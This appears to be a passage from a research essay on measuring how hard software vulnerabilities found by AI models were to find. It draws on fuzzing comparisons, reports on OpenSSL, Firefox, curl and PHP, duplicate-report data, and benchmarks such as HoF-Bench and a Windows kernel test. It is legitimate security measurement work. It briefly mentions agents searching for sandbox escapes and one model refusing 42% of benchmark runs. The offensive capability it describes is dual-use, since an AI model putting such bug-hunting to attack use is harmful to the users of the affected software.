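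The team then checked that the seeds contained the necessary keywords and fuzzed the right program with AFL for 150 processor hours, but AFL didn't find the bug. By the rule of three, this setup would probably need at least 50 processor hours on average to find it. The team also gave AFL a list of useful keywords, but concluded that it would find the bug quickly only from a seed very close to the input that triggers it.

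Fifty processor hours is about three hours on a 16-core machine, so the result doesn't show that the bug was especially hard for fuzzing. The team acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because random changes make most of them invalid, and thought a fuzzer written for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep. The team also didn't report how many AI runs failed. The bug may still have been hard to find, since even with the explanation, the researchers did not find it obvious how to trigger it.

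This result is more modest than the claims about FFmpeg, but it is better evidence because it includes the tool, the setup and the amount of fuzzing, and someone else could repeat it with a better fuzzer.

### All twelve bugs in an OpenSSL release

AISLE (2026) reported that its AI system had found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in its January 2026 release. The company had begun searching OpenSSL in August 2025. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities assigned CVE identifiers in 2025.

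One of the 12 bugs was high severity, one was moderate and ten were low. AISLE may not have found all of them alone. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the moderate one to two AISLE researchers and one person from another organization.

A share of 12 out of 12 depends on who else was looking. If one company runs a new tool on a program for months while few others do, it will get most of the credit even if the bugs are easy to find. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE was credited with five of the seven vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's April release, all of low severity. Other teams had independently reported at least three of those five.

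The ages of AISLE's bugs are more informative than those of Anthropic's examples, because AISLE reported on a complete set instead of picking a few. Fort, who works for AISLE, says that three of the January bugs dated from 1998 to 2000. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that OpenSSL vulnerabilities lasted 7.1 years on average. If all OpenSSL bugs were equally hard to find and their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, about 3% would last 25 years, or fewer than one in a set of 12, so three is surprising. Some of the excess may be due to the age of OpenSSL's code.

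AISLE's system may have found bugs that had been too hard for everyone else, or it may have searched places where few people had looked. Seven of the 12 bugs were in code that reads stored keys, protected messages and time stamps, which may get less attention than the code for encrypted connections. The two explanations are hard to separate because AISLE published neither the cost of its search nor a comparison with fuzzing. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technical officer, praised the quality of the reports, which doesn't show how hard the bugs were to find.

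### The same targets for an older and a newer model

Another way to estimate difficulty is to give two models the same targets and number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues did this with about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input). They graded the worst crash it produced from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

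| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 in total | A few | A few | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced at least twice as many crashes in the lowest two tiers as the older models did, and closer to four times as many if the older models' tier 1 figures include their tier 2 crashes. Many of the extra crashes were therefore harder for the older models to produce, at least in a single run. All the models had the same targets, so the age and reputation of the code could not explain the difference.

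The higher tiers measure discovery less well because they also measure exploitation. Even in the lower tiers, one bug can account for several crashes if it can be reached from different entry points. A single run on each target can't show which crashes were hard to find and which an older model missed by bad luck. Repeated runs could help separate the two, and running a fuzzer on the same targets would show how many of the crashes needed an AI model.

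### Hundreds of bugs in Firefox

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, while an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. That is a twelvefold increase, compared with a two- to fourfold increase between the same two generations of models in the OSS-Fuzz test.

The search had also changed. Anthropic reported the first bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla's engineers then built their own system, which ran many AI agents in parallel, gave each one a file to search and automatically tested the suspected bugs. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found many new vulnerabilities. The increase from 22 to 271 therefore reflects a better model, a better system and probably many more runs. Mozilla did not publish the number of runs or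 their cost.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It generally gave a high rating when a sanitizer reported a dangerous memory error, without checking whether anyone could build a working attack.

Mozilla published details of a dozen bugs, which it chose somewhat arbitrarily from different parts of the browser. One was 15 years old and another 20. One of the dozen involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number in Firefox's layout code. Fuzzers had missed it for years, although the test page that triggered it was very small. Like the FFmpeg bug, it depended on a quantity far larger than any in normal use.

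Other bugs were in places that fuzzers seldom test well. Several could help an attacker escape Firefox's sandbox, but only after the attacker had used a different bug to take over the restricted part of the browser. The AI system could search for these by changing the restricted part's code to behave as an attacker would. Another bug required a hostile DNS server, which the system simulated. Years of ordinary fuzzing are weak evidence that such bugs were hard to find, because the fuzzers were unlikely to create the conditions that trigger them. Fuzzing is stronger evidence for one flaw in the JavaScript engine, because researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed that code extensively.

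Mozilla also gave its own judgement of difficulty. Its engineers had found no kind or complexity of bug that humans could find and Mythos Preview could not, and they had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. A sceptic would take the second observation as evidence that the bugs were ordinary. But Mozilla also notes that an attacker may spend many months of expert work to find a single bug, so finding all 271 could have taken an enormous amount of human effort even if a human could have found each one.

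There were clearly many bugs to find. Mozilla's own chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, so its claim that one such bug in a hardened program would have been a red alert that year seems exaggerated. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Outsiders reported 41 of these, and another 111 came from Mozilla's other internal work, about a third of them from methods such as fuzzing. Established methods were therefore still finding dozens of bugs a month while the AI system found hundreds. The large total is good evidence that the AI system was productive, but not that any one of the bugs was hard to find.

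Unlike the other accounts, Mozilla's logs also record particular failures. The AI agents repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a method that human researchers had used before, but failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block it. Similar records for ordinary bugs, showing which files the agents had searched without success, would help estimate discovery rates.

### One program, many searches

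Several AI systems have searched curl for bugs, one after another. Daniel Stenberg and his fellow maintainers already ran OSS-Fuzz and a range of code-checking tools, and had fixed everything those tools reported. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) writes that he was a little surprised when the AI tool ZeroPath still reported more than 200 new potential problems. After years of checking, the code still had many problems that were easy for ZeroPath to find.

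Over the next several months, ZeroPath, AISLE's system and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 fixes. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for Stenberg, according to his *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

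Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But he also pointed out that the earlier tools had many more bugs to find, and easier ones. As in Geer's frog example, finding less in a later search doesn't show that the searcher is less skilled. A fair comparison would require running all the systems on the same older version of curl.

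The later results complicate the picture further:

| Search in 2026 | Findings reported | Vulnerabilities accepted by curl |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5, plus about 20 ordinary bugs | 1 |
| Mythos and Codex Security, by 24 August | None left | 0 |
| AISLE, late August | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45, plus 23 ordinary bugs | 5 |

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes the August searches of curl. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE's system then produced 29 reports within about a day. The six accepted vulnerabilities were all low severity, and AISLE (2026) says the curl team rejected only one report as false and treated the rest as minor bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the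 same pattern there and had no idea what AISLE was doing differently.

AISLE was selling its system, but curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. The six bugs arguably passed an unusually good test of difficulty, because two capable AI systems had just found nothing. They may also matter to almost nobody, since bugs that occur only in rare configurations are often both hard to find and of little use to an attacker. It is not known how much effort each system spent.

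Anthropic's later results show that curl still had bugs to find after the empty list in August. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service reported in November. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one completely wrong. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a few months earlier. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its history up to May.

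Stenberg adds that AI systems tend to find problems no user has run into. Curl runs on billions of devices, but most use it in similar ways, so its popularity is poor evidence that someone would already have noticed a rare bug. He also says that the AI systems find familiar kinds of mistakes, which fits Mozilla's experience. These bugs were unusual in where they were or what it took to trigger them.

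### Claims from the second half of 2026

Similar reports became common later in the year, but most gave even less information about difficulty. The programmer Simon Willison collects such reports on his weblog. On 19 August the security company Wiz found a serious flaw in the programming language PHP, using its own tool and two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days it had confirmed that attackers could use the flaw to take over websites running Drupal or WordPress. The published timeline starts at the discovery, so readers can tell how quickly Wiz tested the flaw but not how long it had searched. Someone arguing that the flaw was hard to find could say that PHP is so important that many people had probably looked for one like it. A sceptic could reply that at least one other security company had also reported the PHP problems, so more than one team was able to find them.

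The file-copying program rclone shows how quickly search effort can change. Its maintainer received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. This roughly 240-fold rise in the monthly rate must come mostly from more searching and better tools, because the code can't have worsened that much in a month. An old rclone bug reported that summer had probably survived ten years of very little scrutiny, so its age is almost worthless as evidence that it was hard to find.

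In September, the security company Calif announced an attack that could spread through calls in the messaging app WeChat without the victim answering. Calif said its team, working with AI, found the bug and wrote the first working attack in about two days. A defender could see this as evidence of how much AI can speed up expert work, since Calif says a project of this size used to take a larger team months. A sceptic could object that the figure covers only one successful project and, like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, leaves out failed attempts. If the team had also spent two days on each of nine other apps and found nothing, it would have taken 20 days of work to get one success.

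## Do AI systems find bugs that other AI systems would find too?

Others besides Wiz reported the PHP flaw, and other teams independently reported at least three of the five OpenSSL bugs that AISLE found for the April 2026 release. That 60% looks very high next to the collision rate of 10% to 20% a year that the 2017 studies suggested, but with only five bugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Other people had already reported only three of the 40 bugs that Park and Yun's AFuzz found in V8.

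Each of these figures covers the bugs that a single AI system found. Maintainers receive reports from everyone who searches their code, and in 2026 several maintainers complained about duplicate reports.

### Duplicate reports to maintainers

People often report a vulnerability under embargo, meaning everyone who knows about it keeps it secret until a fix is ready. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a discussion of embargoes on the oss-security mailing list on 28 April. The projects Stanley works on were receiving a flood of reports from people using AI models, and he was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same bugs, which would make embargoes pointless.

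Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, replied the next day that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same bug while it was still under embargo. A day later Kroah-Hartman (2026) said the same was happening with the Linux kernel, where different groups sent duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the same discussion that maintainers should treat any bug found with a public AI model as already public. Keeping a bug secret takes maintainers time and can delay the fix. Maintainers also can't know who else has run the same tool. Another researcher would send them a duplicate report, but a criminal might attack users while the maintainers are still keeping the bug secret.

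The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat bugs they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". It asks them not to publish the input that triggers the bug. Torvalds (2026) drew attention to the new rules in *Linux 7.1-rc4* on 17 May. He wrote that duplicates had made the kernel's private security list almost unmanageable, as different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools. Keeping the list private made this worse, since reporters couldn't see each other's reports.

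None of these maintainers says how many bugs had duplicates and how many did not. Ten duplicates in a month could mean that half of 20 bugs had one, or 2% of 500. Maintainers were also receiving many more reports than before, which would bring more duplicates even if each bug were no more likely to have one.

The speed at which duplicates arrived is better evidence that something had changed. In the 2017 Chrome data, about 10% of bugs had a duplicate within 90 days, and two-thirds of those duplicates arrived in the first month. At that pace, only about 1% of bugs would have a duplicate within five days. A project with 100 new bugs a month would see about one duplicate that quick each month, too few to make a mailing list unmanageable.

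However, in 2017 Herr and colleagues stopped counting duplicates once a fix came out, so they would not have counted some of the reports that annoyed Torvalds. He mentions replies telling people that their bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier, and according to the kernel documentation, a significant part of all reports concern bugs already fixed. Herr and colleagues also counted mostly high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, whereas most bugs people send to the kernel's security team are ordinary ones.

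At least one participant, a vendor posting as ROI AI, doubted that duplicates were common. The vendor had reported "a dozen or so" bugs to one major project without anyone calling them duplicates or invalid. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer bad reports. Even if all 12 bugs were unique, the rule of three would only exclude collision rates above about 25%, so the result is consistent with every collision rate measured in 2017.

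Duplicates could also arise if AI models learned about secret bugs from conversations with users. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, considers this unlikely because embargoes last at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. More likely, people were running similar models on the same code.

AI tools may also have been searching the same code. On 27 November, Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to delete a driver called vme_user from the kernel, according to OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026). The driver had no users left, but AI models kept looking for security bugs in it. Bugs there could have survived for years because nobody cared about the driver, then been reported several times in a short period because many people's AI tools searched it. Neither the bugs' age nor the duplicate reports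 would show how hard they were to find.

### Finding AISLE's bugs again

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of the bugs AISLE had found and published could be found again by other AI models. The researchers all worked for AISLE or had ties to it. By July 2026 the company listed 287 CVE records in 78 projects, and the researchers chose 95 of these from eight projects. For each project, they used one old version of the code that contained all the bugs chosen from it. Of the 95 bugs, 45 were in OpenSSL, curl, the encryption library GnuTLS and the Apache web server, all written in C. The other 50 were in web software written in PHP or JavaScript, such as the medical records system OpenEMR.

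For each bug, the researchers pointed the model to one to seven files, always including the main faulty file. These files had a median total of 911 lines. The model did not receive the CVE identifier, a description of the bug or the fix. It could report up to five suspected vulnerabilities per pass, and several rounds of AI review then discarded the weaker ones. In half of the passes, the model first received an AI-written briefing on what the code did and where an attacker's data could enter it.

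A report counted as a match only if it described the same faulty code, the same cause, the same condition under the attacker's control and the same harm. Naming the right file or type of bug was not enough. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged the matches without being shown which model had written each report, but no person checked its judgments.

Ten small or inexpensive models each made four passes over all 95 bugs with the briefing and four without it, for a total of 7,600 attempts. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 bugs in four passes (68%), and the worst, Mistral Small 4, found 38 (40%). Six of the ten found at least 50. The briefing made little difference to these totals.

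Running a model four times instead of once added about 12 to 20 bugs. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug, it missed the same bug in at least one of the four runs. PentesterLab (2026) describes a similar result from the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more of the vulnerabilities than a single run did.

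Mixing models helped a little more than repeating the best one:

| Search | Bugs found, out of 95 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes by GPT-5.6 luna | 65 | $128 |
| One pass by each of the four best models | 68 on average | Not given |
| Twelve passes split among three cheap models | 70 | $66 |
| Forty passes, four by each of the ten models | 84 | Not given |

A second model can find more new bugs than a second pass by the first model, because one model's attempts on a bug tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding each bug on each pass. Four passes will then miss about 6% of the bugs. If the chance is instead 90% for half of the bugs and 10% for the other half, one pass still finds half of the bugs on average, but four passes miss about 33%. A different model may have a 90% chance of finding some of the bugs that the first model usually misses.

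Simecek and colleagues used these results to put the bugs on a scale of difficulty. Their formula comes from the Rasch model, which researchers also use to grade exam questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a scanner finds a bug in one pass, θ is the scanner's strength, δ is the bug's difficulty, and α sets the chance for an average scanner and an average bug. If that chance is 50%, α is zero, and an average scanner has about a 12% chance of finding a bug with a difficulty of 2, while a scanner with a strength of 2 has a 50% chance. The formula fitted the results much better when the researchers allowed repeated passes to succeed or fail together. These difficulties are relative to the ten models in the test, so they can't be compared with a human's search time.

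### How much the models overlapped

The ten models found many of the same bugs. With the briefings, 21 of the 95 bugs were found by all ten models, and 11 were found by none. If each model's successes had fallen at random among the bugs, the chance of all ten finding a given bug would have been about 1 in 500, and of all ten missing it about 1 in 3,000, so either outcome would have been unlikely to occur even once among the 95 bugs.

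The published counts also give a rough collision rate, meaning the chance that a bug found by one model was also found by another model picked at random. The models had 514 successes in total, of which 210 were on the 21 bugs that they all found and 304 were spread over 63 other bugs. The collision rate was between 66% and 88%, depending on how those 304 successes were spread.

This is several times higher than the 2017 rates, but the test made collisions much more likely. Every model looked at the right files, and every bug was one that AISLE's AI system had already found. The models also used the same instructions and the same review process, which followed an earlier AISLE design. Two people who set up their searches independently would probably overlap less.

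The models' findings overlap partly because some bugs are easier to find than others. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript bugs, 63% of the PHP bugs and 31% of the C bugs, and nine of the 11 bugs that every model missed were in C. Differences in bug type don't fully explain this gap. Among flaws in checking who a user is or what they may do, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript bug, compared with 3.0 for each C bug. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a C bug often depends on code outside the files the model was reading. Larger files also made bugs harder to find.

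Bugs that every model found might also be easy for human reviewers to find. All ten models found a flaw in OpenEMR that let an attacker tamper with database queries, and a competent person might well have found it in the same few files. HoF-Bench had no human participants, but giving people the same files and a time limit would show whether the bugs that every model found were easy for everyone or only for AI models.

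Descriptions of the bugs could also have been in the models' training data, since all 95 are public. That can't explain much of the result for the two GPT-OSS models, which found 40 and 52 bugs. OpenAI released both models in August 2025, the month AISLE began searching OpenSSL.

### Pointing a model at the right code

AISLE had already tried small models on several of the bugs that Anthropic used to present Mythos Preview. This smaller test, in April 2026, used open-weight models, which anyone can download, that ran only 3 to 5 billion parameters at a time. Simecek and colleagues say the models recovered much of the published analysis once someone had isolated the relevant code. No model was consistently best, and the ranking changed from one bug to the next.

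This is good evidence that recognising these bugs did not require a model as large as Mythos Preview. It is much weaker evidence that a small model would have found them, because isolating the code removes most of the search and most of its expense. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost almost $20,000. Whoever isolates the code also knows that it contains a bug and how much of the surrounding program the model needs to see.

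AISLE could reply that a system doesn't need a hint if it can afford to examine every file. The HoF-Bench figures suggest that it often can. Four passes by GPT-5.6 luna cost $128 for 95 bugs, or about $1.35 per group of files. At that rate, four passes over a project with 1,000 such groups would cost about $1,350.

Checking the results would cost more. With the briefings, an average model produced about 2.2 different findings per group of files over four passes, so 1,000 groups might produce 2,200 findings, which would take a person 1,100 hours to check at half an hour each. Simecek and colleagues did not test files without known bugs, which might produce fewer findings, and they did not check whether the unmatched findings were real. But their hint probably saved more in human work than in computing, and the bugs would look harder to find if the cost of a search included that work.

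### Forty-five agents and 15 projects

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search without such precise hints. In the experiment, published on 13 August, researchers gave 45 AI agents the same instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum where they could divide up the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

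The researchers compared the coordinating agents with Anthropic's usual method, in which agents work independently and each searches an assigned part of the code. Both groups used Mythos Preview. The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The two groups had only 12 vulnerabilities in common.

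Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the percentage of overlap depends on which method's total it is divided by. The independent agents found 4.5% of the coordinating agents' vulnerabilities, while the coordinating agents found 57% of the independent agents'. The 57% is based on only 21 vulnerabilities, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 34% to 78%.

The two groups also searched different places. The researchers had assigned the independent agents to core directories, but about half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside those directories, so the agents had little chance of finding them. Within the core directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

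A capture-recapture estimate should therefore use only the core directories. If the coordinating agents found 133 vulnerabilities there, and all of the independent agents' finds were there too, the formula gives 133 × 21 / 12, or about 230, of which the two groups together had found about 140. Because both groups used the same model, this at best estimates how many vulnerabilities Mythos Preview tends to find. Even that estimate may be too low, since the coordinating agents were still finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, though they could have kept up that rate by moving to other directories when the core ones became less productive.

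The overlap also depends on how long each group searched. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens. If their 12 matches came at an even pace, they would have matched only about three of the 21 after 6.5 million tokens. With the same model and the same bugs, the collision rate would have been about 14% instead of 57%.

Anthropic's other experiments show how alike agents can be when they share a model and start from the same instructions. In one, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their first code branch the same name. Several agents in a fiction workshop chose the same title for their first story, though they had no guidance on titles. The two vulnerability searches probably overlapped less because the agents had different assignments and could learn from different colleagues.

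### When a new model comes out

A collision, where two or more searchers find the same bug, is evidence that the bug is easy to find, but only if they worked independently. Ten people running the same model on the same file are more like one searcher making ten attempts. Their overlap shows how reliably that model finds the bug, but it is weak evidence of how hard the bug would be for a person, or even a different model, to find.

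Suppose experts search a file for a total of 500 hours a year, and it contains a bug that they find at a rate of one per 10,000 hours. They will take 20 years on average to find it. Then a company releases a model that has a 5% chance of finding the bug in each run, and 200 people run it on that file in the first week. About ten of them will find the bug, and the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 28,000. An expert working without the model would still need 10,000 hours on average.

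This bug would look like one of the easiest in the program to find if judged by ten duplicate reports in a week, but one of the hardest if judged by its 20-year life. Both judgments are right, but for different searchers, so an estimate of difficulty needs to include a date and describe the tools people were using.

Sudden changes of this kind would also make it harder to predict how long a secret bug will last. At the constant loss rate in the RAND data, about 13.5% a year, a stockpile of 100 bugs loses about 13 in its first year. If a new model can find 30 of them and many people use it, the owner might lose most of those 30 within weeks. The other 70 could last as long as before, or longer if people spent less time searching by hand. A loss rate averaged over several years would not show this sudden drop.

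In Anthropic's experiment, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8, although the two runs may not have used the same number of tokens. Many of the vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 missed were probably much harder for it to find than for Mythos Preview.

The system built around the model also affects which bugs are found. AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities in curl just after Mythos and Codex Security had stopped finding new ones. So Torvalds's warning that somebody else has probably found the same bug applies most to people who run a popular model in an ordinary way.

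### What a comparable collision rate would require

To repeat the Harvard study, a project would have to publish how many serious vulnerabilities people reported in a given period and how many of those had a second, independent report before the fix. The report and fix dates also matter, because kernel developers may fix a bug in days, while some Chrome bugs stayed open for months. A fair comparison would use the share of bugs that had a duplicate report within the same number of days after the first.

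The project would also need to record which model and system each reporter used. Suppose that of 200 bugs, 60 were also found by someone using the same model, ten by someone using a different model, and four by someone working without AI. The overall collision rate is 37%, but only 2% of the bugs were found both with and without AI. That 2% would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people were still searching without AI.

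Anthropic could provide data close to RAND's. In April 2026 it had many bugs that maintainers had not yet fixed, and it presumably knows when Mythos Preview found each one. If it published how many of these bugs other people reported independently, and when, researchers could calculate a yearly rediscovery rate as Ablon and Bogart did. They could also check whether the reports clustered after the release of a new model.

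The kernel's new rule may make such a count easier at first, because anyone can read reports on a public list. But people have little reason to report a bug when they can see that someone already has, which is why Torvalds wants the reports to be public. The number of duplicates should therefore fall even if just as many people find the same bugs.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Several teams could independently search the same old version of a program, some with the same model, some with different models and some without AI, and then report everything they found. The eight old versions in HoF-Bench would be convenient to start with if the teams received no hints about which files to read. The experiment would have to use models trained before AISLE's bugs became public, or count only unpublished bugs.

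## How can an evaluator grade a bug that no one had found before?

The 2026 evaluations mostly grade whether a reported bug is real and new, and how much damage it could do, rather than how hard it was to find. Some of their methods can still help estimate difficulty.

### Checking security rules instead of a list of bugs

Many tests score an AI model on whether it finds the bugs on a prepared list. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang team that studied AIxCC) argues that such a test measures only how well a model rediscovers those bugs. The model gets no credit for finding a serious bug that isn't on the list, and the list goes out of date as models improve and developers change the software.

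Their own benchmark scores attacks on 13 Android apps with probes, which are small programs that check whether an app still obeys a particular security rule. One of the apps, Home Assistant, can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app on the phone should be able to change the location it reports. After an attack, a probe reads the location from the server and triggers if it has changed. The probe works even if the attack uses a bug that nobody knew about when the researchers wrote the probe. One of the AI agents tested found such a bug in Home Assistant.

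Five agents made 500 attempts, and 124 triggered a probe. Every successful attempt triggered a probe written for that app. The general probes, which check for problems such as crashes and leaked secrets, were never triggered in the 80 successful attempts where they ran. A test that relied on general probes would have given those 80 attempts no credit, and the bugs would have looked much harder to find than they were.

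Probes show that an attack worked, but not how hard the bug was to find. They can also miss attacks. When Zhang and colleagues replayed their own attacks on 24 vulnerabilities, the probes caught 19.

Their results also show why a failed run can be weak evidence of difficulty. Each agent could submit only one attack per run. In 44 cases, both attempts at a task succeeded and the researchers could identify what the agent had exploited. In 42 of those cases, it exploited the same thing both times. An agent that always stops at an app's easiest bug will never report the second easiest, even if it could find that one too. Claude Opus 5 also refused to continue in 42% of its runs, which lowers its success rate without making any bug harder to find.

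### Seven models and twelve parts of Windows

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had no source code, so they worked from the compiled programs. They had a disassembler, which turns machine code into a more readable form, as well as a debugger and virtual machines with no internet access. Each model could write up to three million tokens per target, and the instructions contained no hints about where a bug might be.

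To get credit, a model had to explain the bug and supply a program that used it to crash the kernel. The researchers ran each program on four fresh machines. An AI judge then checked the explanation against the crash and merged reports that a single fix would resolve. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, also came first in the test. However, on a set of reports with known answers, Claude Opus 5 agreed with all but one of GPT-6 Sol's majority verdicts.

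| Model | Unique bugs | Estimated bounties | Cost of the search | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $296,500 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $160,000 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $57,500 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $68,000 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $30,000 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $38,000 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $11,000 | $92 | $23 |
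| Total | 248 | $661,000 | $26,023 | $105 |

The total of 248 counts a bug twice if two models found it.

The bounty figures come from the maximum awards in one of Microsoft's bounty programmes. A bug counts as $8,000 if it could give an attacker extra privileges, $5,000 if it could let them run code remotely, $2,000 if it could leak information, and $500 if it only crashes the machine. A privilege bug therefore counts as much as 16 crash bugs, regardless of how long either took to find.

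The cost per bug is a better indicator of difficulty, although it excludes the cost of the virtual machines and the judge. But it is the cost of finding any bug, and the models found different ones. GLM 5.3 cost 35 times as much per bug as DeepSeek, but the bugs it found were not necessarily harder to find.

Kim and colleagues used the logs to examine the 110 findings that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer. For 77 of them, another model had already read the faulty function by the same point in its search but never reported a bug there. In one case, all six other models read the function early, and only GLM 5.3 reported the bug, much later. An evaluator who assumed that stronger models find every bug that weaker ones do would have misjudged that bug.

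Repeated searches gave similar totals but different bugs. GPT-6 Sol searched all 12 targets 11 times with various tools. Among searches with the same tools, the highest and lowest totals differed by no more than 21% of the average. The 11 searches together found 125 distinct bugs that still worked on the newer version, but the average bug turned up in only 2.6 searches. Some of that variation came from the tools, since two searches lacked aids that the others had. Even so, a model can have a steady score when which bugs it finds depends heavily on luck.

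### New to whom?

A model might recall a bug from training if Microsoft had already fixed it. To check for this, Kim and colleagues compared a version of Windows from 9 December 2025 with later updates to see what each update fixed. They flagged every finding whose fix came out before the model's training cutoff, using the model's release date for the three models with no published cutoff. This flagged 27 of the 248 findings (11%).

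If the cutoffs and the matching are right, the other 221 findings can't have come from memory of a public fix. Other hints, such as published research on similar bugs in the same driver, could still have helped.

Kim and colleagues also use the term "0-day" more loosely than usual. They apply it to all 70 bugs behind the 110 findings that still worked on the September 2026 version. The crashes show that no update had blocked the attacks, but Microsoft may already have known about a bug if someone else had reported it months earlier.

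The findings that stopped working also show what other people had found. The models made 64 findings in the two most serious classes, and by September Microsoft had repaired the reported mistake in 48 of them, or 75%. That is far above the 13.5% a year in the RAND data, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because a bug that several models found counts several times. Microsoft probably also knew about some of the bugs before December. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, Lbath and colleagues found that software makers took a median of 96 to 119 days, depending on the year, to release a fix after receiving a report. Still, other people were able to find most of the serious bugs that the models found.

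Microsoft had fixed the reported mistake in just 10 of the 70 findings that could only crash the machine. These bugs may have been harder to find, but Microsoft also has less reason to fix them quickly. A missing fix is therefore poor evidence that nobody else has found the bug.

### Accuracy on well-audited code

The survey by Lbath and colleagues draws on more than 50,000 sources up to November 2026, but it does not score how hard a bug is to find. It rates AI systems on how much they do without human help and on what share of their reports are correct. Its closest measure of difficulty is the highest category of correctness, which requires a system to be as accurate as an expert on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years, with evidence that outsiders can check. Claude Mythos Preview reached that category in May 2026, when independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings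 they had assessed.

That category describes the code and the accuracy of the reports, not how hard each bug is to find. A system could qualify by carefully reporting ten easy bugs that auditors had overlooked, while one that found an extremely hard bug might fail because it also raised twenty false alarms. The survey also sets no minimum amount of auditing, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same program qualifies.

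Public records can't easily fill the gap. Lbath and colleagues could establish a bug's age for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the others. They advise people who search for bugs with AI to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. This would help estimate discovery rates, provided people also included runs that found nothing.

### A procedure for grading one bug

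None of these evaluations grades the difficulty of individual bugs. The procedure below combines their methods with the four proxies. It is not an established standard, and nobody has shown that it works.

1. Name the searcher and the target. The searcher includes the model's version, tools, instructions and budget, because these can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer bugs in Windows without its disassembler tools. The target is one bug in one version of the software.
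2. Record the earlier search effort. List any audits and hours of fuzzing, and check whether the existing harnesses ran the faulty code after the bug was introduced into it. If nobody knows, write "unknown" instead of using the bug's age as a substitute.
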